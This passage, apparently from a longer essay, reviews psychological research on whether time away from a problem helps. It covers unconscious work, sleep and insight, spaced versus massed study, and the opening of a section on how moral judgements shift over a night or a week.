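The newest evidence for unconscious work comes from measuring people's pupils. Pupils widen with mental effort, and Macchi, Turco and colleagues (2026) reasoned in *The Eyes as a Mirror of the Unconscious* that unconscious effort might widen them too. They believe that restructuring a problem requires *unconscious analytic thought*, a goal-directed search for the problem's most important relation, rather than a random spread of associations.

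Forty people tried to solve a puzzle about three boxes, one holding two white balls, one two black balls and one a ball of each colour. Every box has the wrong label, and the solver has to identify all three by drawing as few balls as possible. One ball from the box labelled as mixed is enough. Because that label is wrong, both balls in the box must be the colour drawn, and the wrong labels on the other two boxes settle the rest. Nobody solved the puzzle in the first four minutes. After eight minutes of easy sums, the participants tried again for as long as they liked, and eleven succeeded. During the sums, the pupils of these eleven people stayed wide. The pupils of the 29 who failed gradually narrowed, as did those of 42 people who did the sums without seeing the puzzle.

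Macchi and colleagues take this as a sign of sustained unconscious effort, but the evidence is weak. The difference between the groups only just reached significance (p = 0.048) and depends on eleven solvers. Pupils also respond to alertness and interest, and people who stay alert through eight minutes of sums may also be more likely to persist with a hard puzzle. Nobody worked on the puzzle without a break, so the solvers may have needed more time on it rather than a break from it.

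Macchi and colleagues rule out conscious thinking because the groups did equally well at the sums. The solvers completed the fewest, an average of 211, compared with 219 for people who failed to solve the puzzle and 229 for those who never saw it. These differences were not significant, but a small drop in performance would be easy to miss in a group of eleven.

### Talking a problem through

If restructuring depends on something people can't put into words, talking might interfere with it. Schooler, Ohlsson and Brooks reported in 1993 that thinking aloud made people worse at insight problems but not at analytical ones, an effect called *verbal overshadowing*. Some later studies found no such effect. In *A Meta-Analytic Review of Verbal Overshadowing Effect on Insight Problem Solving*, Kiyokawa and Dienes reanalysed the experiments with Bayes factors, which can distinguish evidence of no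 effect from a lack of data. They concluded that some of the studies had been wrong to report that talking did no harm. The effect is therefore more credible than a simple count of positive and negative results would suggest, though they think it may depend on the circumstances.

Macchi and colleagues regard this interference as a sign that speech blocks unconscious analytic thought, but fixation would explain it just as well. People can report only what is in working memory. At an impasse, that is mostly the approach that isn't working, and describing it aloud may keep it there. Under either explanation, the remedy is silence rather than a long break. People in a moral discussion have to explain their reasons to one another, but they might still do better with some quiet before they speak.

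### Which explanations need time to pass

Of these explanations, only spreading activation, recovery from fatigue and forgetting require time itself to pass. The experiments on activation concern breaks of minutes, and a tired person needs rest rather than weeks of delay. The explanations based on cues and changes of setting depend on events, and unnoticed thinking requires time spent working on the problem. A month usually provides plenty of both, but a well-planned afternoon might also provide enough.

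Forgetting is the best candidate for a waking process that takes weeks, since strong convictions presumably fade more slowly than misleading words in a puzzle. Gilhooly notes that a wrong idea may weaken because it decays, because new material interferes with it or because the mind inhibits it. Decay would take time whatever the person did. But if interference is the main cause, a few days full of new people and new problems could weaken a fixed idea more than a month of sitting at home.

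## Does sleep produce insight?

Everyday advice is to sleep on a problem, but a ten-minute laboratory break doesn't include a night's sleep. Memory consolidation gives us some reason to take that advice seriously. If the sleeping brain changes how memories relate to one another as well as storing them, it could restructure a problem without any effort from the person. That benefit would depend on elapsed time, because a night's sleep can't be compressed into half an hour.

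### How sleep could reorganise knowledge

The usual explanation begins with two memory stores, described in *Insights into sleep's role for insight* (Verleger, Rose and colleagues, 2013). The hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, takes in new experiences during the day. Mostly during sleep, it passes them to the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, which holds long-term knowledge. This arrangement lets people learn new things without overwriting what they already know.

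The brain appears to transfer memories by replaying them. Neurons that fire when a rat learns a maze fire again in similar patterns while it sleeps. In humans, hippocampal areas that are active while learning a route become active again during sleep, and people who show more of this reactivation remember the route better afterwards. Sanders, Osburn and colleagues (2019) cite both findings in *Targeted Memory Reactivation During Sleep Improves Next-Day Problem Solving*.

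Replay might also produce knowledge that the person didn't have while awake. Suppose a man meets twenty colleagues on his first day in a new job, and everyone he meets on the third floor is an engineer. If his brain replays the meetings that night, each name and face comes up only once or twice, but the link between the third floor and engineering comes up repeatedly. By morning the link may be strong enough for him to notice. Researchers usually credit non-REM sleep (stages N1, N2 and N3) with extracting patterns like this.

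REM sleep, which normally follows non-REM sleep, may make it easier to connect weakly related ideas. *REM sleep favors the restructuring of problem-related semantic associations* (Bieth, Decat and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which researchers woke people from REM sleep and tested how quickly they identified a word after seeing another. People were faster with weakly related pairs, such as "thief" and "wrong", than with closely related ones, such as "hot" and "cold". Some theories therefore propose that the brain finds what recent memories have in common during non-REM sleep, then connects them in new ways during REM sleep.

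Löwe, Petzka and colleagues (2025), in *N2 sleep promotes the occurrence of ‘aha’ moments in a perceptual insight task*, speculate that sleep might also help by weakening connections between neurons in general, so that people return to a task with a "cleaner slate". This resembles the idea that a break helps because fixation fades. Löwe and colleagues point out that if replay assembles the solution during sleep, people should know it as soon as they return to the task, whereas if sleep only weakens the old approach, they still have to find the solution, which may take a while.

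### A hidden rule in strings of digits

Much of the evidence comes from the *number reduction task*. The participant sees a row of eight digits, each 1, 4 or 9, and reduces it to a single digit by working from left to right. Two identical digits give that digit, so 4 and 4 give 4, and two different digits give the third one, so 1 and 4 give 9. The participant types each answer and combines it with the next digit.

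In the row 1 1 4 4 9 4 9 4, the first two digits give 1. Each answer then pairs with the next digit in the row: 1 and 4 give 9, 9 and 4 give 1, 1 and 9 give 4, 4 and 4 give 4, 4 and 9 give 1, and 1 and 4 give 9. The seven answers are 1, 9, 1, 4, 4, 1 and 9, and the last is the solution.

The experimenters don't tell participants that the last three answers always repeat the previous three in reverse order. In the example, 9, 1, 4 is followed by 4, 1, 9. The seventh answer is therefore always the same as the second, and anyone who notices this can stop after two steps. The digits change from row to row, so nobody can find the rule just by repeating the same finger movements. The experimenters can tell when someone has found it because that person suddenly starts finishing each row after the second answer.

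In *Sleep inspires insight*, Wagner, Gais and colleagues (2004) used the task to compare sleep with wakefulness. Participants worked through 90 rows, took an eight-hour break and then worked through up to 300 more. During the break, one group slept overnight, another stayed awake overnight, and a third stayed awake during the day. Verleger and colleagues report that 13 of the 22 people who slept (59%) found the rule in the second session, compared with 5 of 22 (23%) in each of the waking groups.

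Two more groups, of 20 people each, did both sessions without a break, one in the evening and the other in the morning after a night's sleep. Five people in each group (25%) found the rule. Sleep helped only people who had already practised the task, so being well rested does not seem to explain why the sleepers did better in the main comparison.

People who spent eight waking hours away from the task did no better than people who had no break. The groups were too small to rule out a modest benefit from time awake, but on this task the break seems to have helped only people who slept through it.

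If two fewer sleepers had found the rule, the sleep group would not have differed statistically significantly from either waking group. Later analyses by members of the same team suggest a mechanism. According to Verleger and colleagues, N3 sleep helped people who had already picked up the regularity without being aware of it, as shown by how quickly they typed the predictable answers. On this account, sleep allowed people to put into words what they had already learned.

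Some people find the rule without sleeping, and they may differ from the others at the outset. In another experiment that Verleger and colleagues describe, 26 people did a shorter version of the task in one long session, and six found the rule. From the first block of rows, these six had a stronger electrical brain response when the digits appeared, although they typed their answers no faster than the others. Verleger and colleagues suggest that the six were monitoring their own work more closely.

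### Insight problems and magic tricks

Sleep could help people find a rule that runs through hundreds of rows but do nothing to help them work out how to plant four trees at equal distances from each other. The rule is there in the material, and each new row is another example of it. The tree puzzle is a single problem, and solving it requires giving up the assumption that the ground is flat.

*Sleep Does Not Promote Solving Classical Insight Problems and Magic Tricks* reports a test of the second kind. Monika Schönauer and her colleagues randomly assigned 77 people to four groups and showed them ten short films of magic tricks. In one film, a magician carries a large bowling ball in a thin suitcase. Participants tried to work out how each trick was done and also attempted three classic puzzles. One puzzle showed the false equation VIII = VI − II in matchsticks, and people had to correct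 it by moving one match. The solution is to move a match from the equals sign to the minus sign, which gives VIII − VI = II.

Two of the groups made a short first attempt, had several hours off and then made a longer second attempt. One slept for three hours during the break, while the other read magazines and played board games with the experimenters. The remaining two groups had their sleep or waking time before the first attempt, then made both attempts without a break. This design separates the effect of sleeping between attempts from the effect of simply having slept.

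People worked out an average of 2.7 tricks on the first attempt and 1.4 more on the second. Sleep had no detectable effect on how many more they solved or how often solutions came suddenly.

The magic-trick result counts against a large benefit of sleep for these problems, but it doesn't rule out a small one. On the bell-curve model used earlier, the difference between sleeping and waking in Wagner and colleagues' experiment corresponds to a d of about 1. With groups the size of those in the magic-trick experiment, researchers would detect an effect that large about four times in five, but they would usually miss one of 0.29, the average for incubation in general.

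Other studies have also failed to find a benefit. In another 2018 paper, *Incubation, not sleep, aids problem-solving*, Brodt, Pöhlchen and colleagues, a team that overlaps with Schönauer's, concluded that people gained from time away from a problem but gained no more by sleeping during it. Steffen Gais co-wrote both papers and worked on the original study with Wagner, so these null results did not come from researchers hostile to the idea. Bieth and colleagues cite a further study in which a daytime nap didn't help people with an ambiguous crime riddle.

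Results with the three-word remote associates problems are mixed. Bieth and colleagues describe a study in which people did better after a nap with REM sleep, but only if they had already seen the answers in a seemingly unrelated task. In another study, sleep did not help people with problems they had previously failed to solve. The positive result fits the idea that sleep helps people use what they have already learned better than it fits the idea that sleep supplies answers they have never seen.

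### Two nap studies, two different stages

A full night includes every stage of sleep, so studying whole nights can't easily show which stage matters. In *Sleep onset is a creative sweet spot*, Lacaux, Andrillon and colleagues (2021) tried to isolate the first moments of sleep using a method attributed to Thomas Edison. He is said to have napped holding metal balls so that the noise of their falling would wake him as he dropped off.

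Their 103 participants practised the number reduction task and then spent twenty minutes reclining in a dark room with their eyes closed, each holding a light plastic bottle, while the researchers recorded their brain activity. Afterwards they worked through another 270 rows. The researchers left out the 16 people who had found the rule before the break and sorted the other 87 by the deepest stage of sleep they had reached. The N1 group had slept for only about a minute on average.

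Löwe and colleagues used almost the same nap with a different task. Participants saw a cloud of moving dots and pressed one of two keys, learning from feedback which directions of movement went with which key. On the hardest trials only 5% of the dots moved together, so people were barely better than chance. Fifty trials before the nap, the colour of the dots also began to indicate the right key, but nobody told the participants. Those who noticed suddenly became accurate even on the hardest trials. Participants had hundreds more trials after the nap to notice the link.

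Löwe and colleagues preregistered two predictions based on the earlier study. They expected people in the N1 group to do better than those who stayed awake, and better than those who reached N2.

| Deepest stage reached | Found the digit rule (Lacaux and colleagues) | Noticed the colour cue (Löwe and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Awake throughout | 15 of 49 (31%) | 10 of 18 (56%) |
| N1 | 20 of 24 (83%) | 14 of 22 (64%) |
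| N2 | 2 of 14 (14%) | 24 of 28 (86%) |

The data supported neither prediction. The N1 group did about as well as the people who stayed awake, and the N2 group, which was predicted to do worse than the N1 group, did best. Only the difference between N2 and wakefulness was significant in a standard test, and it would have lost significance if one fewer person in the N2 group had noticed the colours. Löwe and colleagues also report Bayes factors, which give stronger support for a benefit of N2. But since they had predicted the opposite, their result needs to be repeated in new participants before anyone relies on it.

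The two studies are more consistent about sleep as a whole. With the N1 and N2 groups combined, 58% of sleepers in the first study found the rule, compared with 31% of those who stayed awake. In the second study the figures were 76% and 56%, but that difference was not significant. A nap may therefore help, but the two studies disagree about which part of it is responsible.

Differences between the tasks may explain some of the disagreement. The digit rule was present from the first row, whereas the colour cue appeared only after people had spent 350 trials learning to judge movement. Lacaux and colleagues suggest that their N2 group may have woken before a longer brain process had finished. That explanation fits poorly with the later study, in which people also had at most twenty minutes to sleep and the N2 group did best.

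In both studies, people typically returned from the nap without the answer. In the first, they found the rule after another 94 rows on average, roughly half an hour after waking, and this delay did not differ significantly between those who had slept and those who hadn't. Dreamlike images at the edge of sleep also made no difference, even when they were about the task. These results fit better with the idea that sleep weakens an old approach or prepares people to notice something than with the idea that people wake with the answer. On that account, they still need working time after sleep to find the solution.

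People may not even need to fall asleep. Lacaux and colleagues cite an experiment by Craig, Ottaway and Dewar in which ten minutes of quiet rest in a dim room more than doubled the number of people who found a hidden rule, compared with ten minutes of activity. Nobody checked whether the resting participants stayed awake, so some may have drifted briefly into N1. But if quiet rest is enough, ten minutes of it could give people much of the benefit that Wagner and colleagues found after a night's sleep.

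### Sorting people by the sleep they happened to get

Wagner and colleagues assigned people to sleep or stay awake. In the two nap studies, everyone had the same opportunity to sleep, and the researchers grouped people afterwards by their brain activity during that time. Grouping people this way makes it much harder to tell whether sleep caused the difference.

People who lie awake in a dark room for twenty minutes may be worried about the test or still going over the digits, and people who sink quickly into N2 may be badly short of sleep. Those who reach only N1, the stage in between, might be calm and alert, and such people might be more likely to find the rule whether or not they nap. The sleep stage would then indicate who is likely to find the rule without helping them find it.

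Lacaux and colleagues checked for such differences and found that their groups had done equally well on the task before the break and reported similar motivation. Of the 16 people who found the rule before the break, only three then had a nap that reached N1 and no further, so people who are good at finding rules don't seem especially prone to that kind of nap. These checks help, but 16 people are too few to settle the matter. Verleger and colleagues also describe an experiment with 26 people in which those who later found the rule already had different brain responses from the others when both groups were typing equally fast. Equal performance before a nap therefore doesn't show that the groups were equally likely to have an insight.

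A better experiment would randomly assign people to be woken from a nap at the first sign of N1, woken after a few minutes of N2, or kept awake. Researchers would then compare the groups as assigned, including people who never fell asleep. Random assignment would spread any differences in temperament or tiredness across the groups.

Löwe and colleagues also claim that the break itself increased insight, but the evidence for this is even weaker. Their experiment had no group that kept working, so they took a baseline from their earlier study, in which 49 of 99 people (49.5%) noticed the colour cue without a break. In the nap study, 48 of 68 (71%) noticed it. The difference is too large to be due to chance alone, but something other than the break could have caused it.

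The two studies took place at different times, and the researchers had slightly changed how hard the movement was to see. People in the nap study had also cut their sleep by about a third the night before and avoided caffeine so that they would nap more easily. Any of these differences could have affected how many people noticed the colours, and a control group drawn at random from the same volunteers would have avoided them. Of the people who rested but didn't sleep, 56% noticed the colours, only six percentage points more than the baseline, so there is little sign that a break without sleep helped.

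Löwe and colleagues acknowledge that they did not randomly assign people to sleep, rest or continue working. Lacaux and colleagues likewise say it is unclear whether some characteristic of their participants led them into N1.

### REM sleep and a riddle

In most studies, if people solve more problems after sleeping, researchers infer that sleep restructured the problems in their minds. Bieth and colleagues tried to measure restructuring separately from success. They gave participants a riddle, asking them to explain how a girl called Zoe could throw a stone and see it land in the sky. The answer is that Zoe is playing hopscotch, where children throw a stone into spaces drawn on the ground, and in France the last space is called the sky.

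Participants tried the riddle for ten minutes, then rated how closely related the words were in every possible pair from a list of 20 words connected with the riddle. The 190 ratings gave the researchers a map of each person's associations. Participants then had a 90-minute break, in which some napped and others stayed awake and worked on a 1,000-piece jigsaw puzzle. Afterwards they tried the riddle again and repeated the ratings, so the researchers could see how each map had changed.

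As predicted, people who had reached REM sleep had moved words that are usually far apart closer together, compared with people who stayed awake. A further analysis suggested that concepts tied to the obvious but useless reading of the riddle, in which there is a real sky overhead, had become less central. The changes were small, however. Differences between the groups in how remote words shifted accounted for at most about 2% of the variation in any measure.

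These new associations did not lead to more solutions. Among people who had failed at the first attempt, 4 of the 20 who stayed awake (20%) solved the riddle after the break, compared with 1 of the 20 who had non-REM sleep alone (5%) and 5 of the 44 who reached REM sleep (11.4%). The group that stayed awake had the highest solution rate, but the differences were not significant.

Only ten people found the answer, too few for the researchers to test whether the solvers were those whose associations had changed most. The crucial step in the argument from REM sleep to insight therefore remains untested. The researchers also decided who would nap but not who would reach REM sleep, and those who reached it slept for 75 minutes on average, compared with 40 for the other nappers. A statistical check found no sign that the extra sleep explained the changes in association.

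Bieth and colleagues offer reasons why the riddle may have been a poor test. It was very hard, and the associations may have needed to change more before anyone noticed a solution. Participants also didn't know they would see the riddle again, and other research suggests that sleep favours memories people expect to need. Someone with a real decision to make knows she will return to it, so sleep may help her more than it helped the participants.

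Still, the finding is useful because it suggests that sleep can change how people connect ideas without bringing them closer to the right answer. Someone who wakes up seeing a question differently has some evidence that these connections have changed, but not necessarily that their new view is closer to the truth.

### Playing sounds to sleeping people

The best evidence that the sleeping brain can work on an unsolved problem comes from an experiment that changed what happened during sleep. Sanders and colleagues gave people puzzles in the evening and played a different sound with each one. Once participants had failed to solve six puzzles, they learned which sound went with which puzzle. They took home a device that monitored their sleep. When it detected deep (N3) sleep, it quietly played the sounds for three of the six unsolved puzzles. Everyone did this on two evenings, with new puzzles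 each time.

In the morning, participants had four more minutes for each puzzle. The 57 people in the analysis solved 31.7% of the puzzles whose sounds had played during the night and 20.5% of the others. Over both nights, that is about 1.9 puzzles out of six, compared with 1.2.

This design avoids the main weakness of the nap studies. It compared each person with themselves, on the same nights and with the same amount of sleep, so differences in temperament or tiredness can't explain the result. A computer program chose the puzzles, and neither the participants nor the experimenters knew which ones. The sounds contained no hints, so they could affect the result only by reminding the sleeping brain of the puzzle, presumably by triggering replay.

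The experiment doesn't show that sleep is better than staying awake, because nobody stayed awake. It also can't show whether the sounds helped people solve the puzzles they were paired with or made the other puzzles harder by drawing replay away from them. If the sounds only drew replay away, people would have solved just as many puzzles on a night without them. Participants also didn't remember more details of the puzzles whose sounds had played, which we might have expected if replay had strengthened their memories.

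The researchers did not preregister the study, and later evidence is mixed. Bieth and colleagues cite a 2021 paper by Beijamini and colleagues which, according to its title, found that sleep helped with problem solving but replaying cues brought "no additional gain". They also cite a more recent study in which cues during non-REM sleep helped most with puzzles that tend to fix people on a wrong idea. That result would fit with forgetting, or with starting afresh, at least as well as with extracting a pattern.

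In Sanders and colleagues' study, people did better with one set of puzzles than with the other, though the same night passed for both. If that result holds up, what the brain does during those hours would matter more than how many hours pass, even in a process that can only happen during sleep.

### Which tasks benefit

The evidence is strongest for tasks in which people have already seen many examples of a regularity without noticing it. Wagner and colleagues' experiment supports this directly. The two nap studies also suggest it, although neither can establish that sleep was the cause. Löwe and colleagues cite a review by Lerner and Gluck that also found the largest effects of sleep in tasks that involve extracting hidden regularities. Replay may explain this, since replaying many memories that share a pattern could help people detect it.

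The evidence that sleep produces insight is much weaker for single problems that require people to give up an assumption. Sleep helped no more than wakefulness with magic tricks, matchstick puzzles or the hopscotch riddle. The experiment with sounds suggests that the sleeping brain can work usefully on such problems, but not that people should expect to solve more of them after a night's sleep than after a day spent on other things.

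Moral questions can take either form. A manager who has listened to dozens of complaints might realise the next morning that nearly all of them came from people who were afraid to speak in meetings. Like the rule in the digits, this is a pattern across many cases. A daughter deciding whether to move her father into a care home has one case, and she may already know all she is going to know about it. Sleep will leave her less tired, but the puzzle experiments give her less reason than the manager to expect an answer from it.

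For either kind of problem, these experiments covered only one nap or one night between the first attempt and the next, so they don't show whether more nights would add anything.

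## Do the same hours of study teach more when they are spread out?

Memory researchers have come closer than anyone else to the strict test of elapsed time. In their usual experiment, people study some material, study it again after a wait, and take a test later. The experimenter varies the wait but keeps the amount of study the same. People usually remember more when they spread their study over separate sessions, a gain called the *spacing effect*. Some experiments last for months, which incubation experiments almost never do.

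Unobserved extra work is also less of a problem in these experiments, because they teach facts such as who invented snow golf, which few people would think about for three weeks.

### Equal study, different gaps

*Distributed Practice in Verbal Recall Tasks* (Cepeda, Pashler and colleagues, 2006) reviewed 317 experiments in which people learned words, facts or passages and later had to recall them. It compared spaced study with *massed* study, which has no break. For the same total study time, people recalled 47.3% of the material after spaced study and 36.7% after massed study. Spaced study led to better recall in 259 of the 271 comparisons.

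We can learn little from that average about weeks or months. The review counted study as spaced if as little as one second separated two presentations of an item, and in 240 of the 271 comparisons the test came within a day. The more useful finding is that recall improved as the gap between sessions grew, up to a point, and then levelled off or fell. The best gap also depended on how long people had to remember the material. It was less than a minute for a test within a minute, and a month or more for a test at least six months later.

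Several well-known long-term studies did not keep total study time equal. Harry Bahrick and his co-workers taught four people foreign vocabulary, with 14, 28 or 56 days between sessions. Five years later, the four recalled 60% of the words they had studied at 56-day intervals and 36% of those they had studied at 14-day intervals. But in every session they kept studying until they knew all the words. They forgot more over longer gaps and had to relearn more, and this extra study may explain some of the benefit.

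Cepeda, Vul and colleagues (2008), in *Spacing Effects in Learning*, avoided this problem by fixing the amount of practice in the second session. They taught people 32 obscure facts over the internet, and 1,354 participants completed the experiment. In the first session, participants went through the questions until they had answered each one correctly once. The second session, between three minutes and 105 days later, tested them twice on every fact and showed them the right answer each time. The final test came 7, 35, 70 or 350 days after that. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of 26 combinations of gap and delay.

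| Delay before the test | Best gap of those tried | Best gap estimated from the curve | Gain in recall over no gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 1 day | 3 days | 10% |
| 35 days | 11 days | 8 days | 59% |
| 70 days | 21 days | 12 days | 111% |
| 350 days | 21 days | 27 days | 77% |

Up to a point, the groups with longer gaps remembered more, even though more time had passed since they first studied the facts. More people dropped out of the longer schedules, but those who left knew about as many of the facts at the start as those who stayed. Working time was closely but not exactly matched across the groups, because people could take as long as they liked to answer each question.

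Too long a gap between study sessions reduced recall less than too short a gap. The 2006 review gives figures from one of the laboratory experiments that Cepeda, Coburn and colleagues later published in *Optimizing Distributed Practice*. On a test 24 weeks after their second session, people recalled 33% of the material if the sessions had been a day apart, 56% if four weeks apart and 45% if 24 weeks apart.

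### One case in numbers

Among people in the 2008 experiment who were tested after 70 days, those with a 21-day gap recalled 111% more than those with no gap. If someone with no gap remembered 10 of the 32 facts, someone with a 21-day gap would have remembered about 21.

Cepeda and colleagues also fitted a formula to their results:

recall = A × (1 + 0.011t)^(−R)

Here t is the number of days since the second session, A is the proportion of facts that people can recall immediately after it, and R is how fast they forget. With no gap between the sessions, A is 1 and R is about 2.1. With a 21-day gap, A drops to 0.93, presumably because one short review doesn't restore everything people have forgotten, but R drops to about 1.0.

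According to the formula, people with no gap recall more at first, 100% of the facts compared with the other group's 93%. They lose this lead after about six days, and by day 70 they recall 30% compared with the other group's 52%. These numbers are approximate, and the formula understates the gain the researchers measured at 70 days. The early lead is an extrapolation, because nobody took the final test before day 7.

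Other evidence suggests that massed study does well at first. The best gap improved scores on a multiple-choice test by only 1% after a week, compared with 60% after 350 days. In the 2006 review, people tested within two hours of their last session recalled 54.0% of the material after a gap of one minute to three hours between sessions, and 35.7% after a gap of two days to four weeks. That comparison is rough because the two figures come from different experiments.

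### Why a gap might help

One explanation is that when people meet a fact again, they try to recall the first time they saw it, and recalling it with some effort strengthens the memory. After three minutes, recall is too easy to help much, and after a year it may be impossible. In an experiment by Thios and D'Agostino, longer gaps helped only when people had to retrieve what they had seen before.

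Another explanation is varied context. A memory includes some of the circumstances in which it was formed, such as the room, the person's mood and what else was on her mind. These change over time, so two sessions a month apart link the fact to a wider range of circumstances, some of which are more likely to resemble those of the test. Seabrook and Dienes explained their anagram results in a similar way. The 2006 review describes computer simulations in which drifting context alone made recall rise and then fall as the gap between sessions grew, and made the best gap longer for later tests. But deliberately varying how people study an item often doesn't improve their recall.

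Consolidation could also explain why spacing helps. Wickelgren proposed that a second study session creates a new memory that inherits the stability of the first. The first memory has longer to stabilise over a week than over a day, but after a year it may be gone. An experiment by Hintzman and colleagues counts against this account. If a second session came too soon and interrupted consolidation, it should weaken what people learned in the first, but the experiment suggested that people instead learn less from the second.

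That result fits a simpler explanation, that people pay less attention to something they have just seen. Reduced attention probably contributes when the gap is a few seconds. It explains less well why the best gap is several weeks when the test is a year away, since the facts would no longer seem fresh after a day or two.

The explanations differ in how long the gaps between study sessions need to be. A teacher could vary the context within an afternoon by changing the room, the examples and the people present. Retrieval becomes difficult only once people have begun to forget, but doing other work between sessions might make them forget sooner. Consolidation would be the hardest to speed up. The experiments establish that gaps of days and weeks improve memory, but not which of these processes is responsible.

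### Memory or understanding?

One question in the 2008 experiment asked which European nation eats the most spicy Mexican food. People can remember that the answer is Norway without understanding anything about Norway. To learn whether spacing helps with moral understanding, we need evidence from tasks that require people to grasp a reason or apply an idea to a new case.

Early reviews gave some grounds for doubt. Moss's 1996 review, as summarised by Cepeda and colleagues, found that spacing helped in more than 80% of studies of verbal learning and of motor skills. It helped in only a third of studies of intellectual skills such as calculation, and half of the studies of these skills showed no effect. *A Meta-Analytic Review of the Distribution of Practice Effect* (Donovan and Radosevich, 1999) found an average effect of 0.46 across 63 studies of many kinds, with the largest benefits on simple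 tasks.

Mathematics is a better test than trivia because students usually have to use a method on numbers they haven't seen. *A Meta-analytic Review of the Effectiveness of Spacing and Retrieval Practice*, by Murray, Horner and Göbel, pooled 27 studies comparing spaced with massed practice in mathematics. The average effect was 0.28 on a scale almost identical to d, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.19 to 0.38. This is about as large as the average incubation effect and much smaller than the effects the 2008 experiment found for facts.

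In ten of these studies, students learned one or a few procedures on their own, such as counting the possible arrangements of a set of objects. The average effect was 0.43, although results varied widely. *No Robust Effect of Distributed Practice on the Short- and Long-Term Retention* (2020), for example, found no dependable benefit for mathematical procedures. In the other 17 studies, teachers spread practice through a course, and the average effect was 0.24. The difference between the two averages was not statistically significant.

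The course studies are also harder to interpret because spreading out the practice on each topic usually mixes the topics together, which psychologists call *interleaving*. A student who does twenty problems of one type in a row knows which method to use before she reads the next one, but if the types are mixed, she has to work out what type each problem is. Murray, Horner and Göbel cite an earlier meta-analysis that found an average effect of 0.34 for interleaving in mathematics. They also cite research suggesting that the contrast between types adds a benefit beyond that of spacing.

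A teacher can contrast different types of problem within a single lesson, without spreading them over weeks. This matters for moral learning because much of the difficulty lies in classifying cases. Someone learning to distinguish between lies told to protect a friend and lies told to protect oneself might learn more by comparing the two in one afternoon than by studying them a month apart.

Studies of mathematics learning also give only weak support to the idea that effortful retrieval explains the benefit of spacing. In seven studies that compared retrieving material with restudying it, retrieval had an average advantage of 0.18, but the confidence interval ran from −0.07 to 0.44, which is consistent with either a worthwhile benefit or none at all.

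### Classrooms and new problems

*The Distributed Practice Effect on Classroom Learning* (Mawson and Kang, 2025) covers only studies in real classes, with material the students would have been learning anyway. Across 22 reports with more than 3,000 students, spacing had an average effect of 0.54 (confidence interval 0.31 to 0.77). On the bell-curve model used earlier, this would raise the share of students who pass a given test from 40% to about 61%.

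Results varied widely around the average. Studies of language learning consistently found large benefits, while studies of mathematics found smaller ones that were more often statistically insignificant. One study of 120 students reported an effect of 3.11, which is implausibly large for a change of timetable. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects. Mawson and Kang attribute this to differences in method rather than to publication bias, since many of the studies they found had non-significant results. But journals may have rejected other studies with weak results. In some of the classroom studies, the spaced group also had its last session closer to the test, which would have helped that group even if spacing itself had no effect.

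The results that Mawson and Kang left out of their meta-analysis matter most for understanding. In two of the studies, students took lessons in critical thinking and were tested on whether they remembered the lessons and whether they could apply them. Mawson and Kang used only the memory scores, so their average describes how much students retained. They suggest that spacing may help less when students have to transfer what they have learned to an unfamiliar situation.

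*The Effect of Spaced Repetition on Learning and Knowledge Transfer* (2025) reports a randomised trial that measured both in 26,258 family doctors and residents who were taking a regular online assessment. Some of them saw six of their earlier questions again, once or twice, over fifteen months. The researchers gave priority to questions that the doctors had answered wrongly but with confidence. On a test of learning in the next quarter, doctors who had seen repeated questions answered 58.0% correctly, and the others answered 43.2% correctly (d = 0.62). About a year later, everyone answered rewritten versions of their six questions. The doctors who had seen repeated questions scored 58.3%, and the others scored 52.4% (d = 0.26).

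The effect may have been smaller on the rewritten questions because transfer is harder, but the doctors would also have forgotten some of the material over the year that had passed. The trial doesn't meet the strict test either, because the control group had no repetition. Doctors who saw the questions twice also did better than those who saw them once. These results are good evidence that returning to a question helps people use what they learned, but the extra practice could explain the benefit even if the gaps had no effect.

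The Learning Scientists' *Spaced Retrieval Practice Benefits Long-Term Learning and Transfer* describes a study in which precalculus students did better on the final exam when they had practised topics at intervals. They also appeared to do better than a control group on topics that both groups had practised all at once, possibly because spacing some of the material helped with the rest. If the effect is real, it would be evidence of understanding, since later topics in mathematics build on earlier ones. But the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.058), and the researchers acknowledge other possible explanations.

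None of the classroom studies in Mawson and Kang's review tested students more than 42 days after their last session. These studies therefore can't show whether new ideas gradually connect with older knowledge over months or years, which is closer to what people mean when they say a lesson took time to sink in.

### What a fast learner might lose

Suppose a man spends a weekend reading the arguments for and against eating meat. By Sunday evening he can follow each step, state the best objection to his own view and say why he rejects it. The spacing experiments suggest that if he never returns to the subject, he will remember less of this after two months than if he had spread the same hours over several weeks. He may still know what he concluded but no longer be able to explain why.

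Cepeda and colleagues warn that cramming can produce "misleadingly high levels of immediate mastery", so the man's confidence on Sunday is a poor guide to what he will be able to explain in the spring. If he can no longer explain it, he has lost part of his moral understanding, even if he still holds the right view.

The experiments give much less reason to think he understood the arguments badly on Sunday. If he had to make a decision that evening, massed study might have served him as well as spaced study, or better, because everything he had read would still be fresh. It would serve him worse when he had to defend the decision later or apply his reasons to a case he hadn't considered.

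## What happens to moral judgements over a night or a week?

In the experiments on puzzles and study schedules, researchers could mark each answer right or wrong. They could check whether a participant had joined the necklace for 15 cents, or remembered that Norway eats the most spicy Mexican food. Moral dilemmas have no agreed right answers. In the best-known one, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one. Suppose a student says on Monday that nobody should divert it and says a week later that somebody should. A psychologist can record that her answer changed, but can't record that it improved without first settling a dispute that divides moral philosophers.

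Psychologists therefore classify the answers by type rather than scoring them as right or wrong. They call sacrificing one person to save several the *utilitarian* or consequentialist choice, because it is based on the outcome. They call refusing to do so the *deontological* choice, because it is based on duties and rights. An increase in utilitarian answers after a delay counts as progress only for someone who already thinks utilitarians are right about such cases.

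Some researchers have tried to assess moral reasoning without deciding which answer is correct. They check, for example, whether a person gives the same answer twice or whether good arguments persuade her more than bad ones. These checks can detect some failures of reasoning, but most of the evidence on moral judgement and time shows only whether people's answers change.

### A morning, a nap and an afternoon

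In *Daytime REM sleep affects emotional experience but not decision choices* (2017), Cellini, Lotto and colleagues gave 60 university students one set of moral dilemmas at 9 am and another at 5 pm. At noon, 40 of them came back to the laboratory for a nap of up to two hours, while the other 20 went about their day. Seventeen of the nappers reached REM sleep and 23 did not. The students expected an attention test in the afternoon, so they had no reason to go over the dilemmas.

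The researchers expected REM sleep to increase utilitarian choices. According to one influential theory, people refuse to sacrifice someone because the thought upsets them, and they must think deliberately to overrule that reaction. According to another, REM sleep preserves the memory of an upsetting experience but makes it less upsetting. If both are right, people should accept a sacrifice more readily after REM sleep, especially in cases like the footbridge dilemma, where the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large man in front of it.

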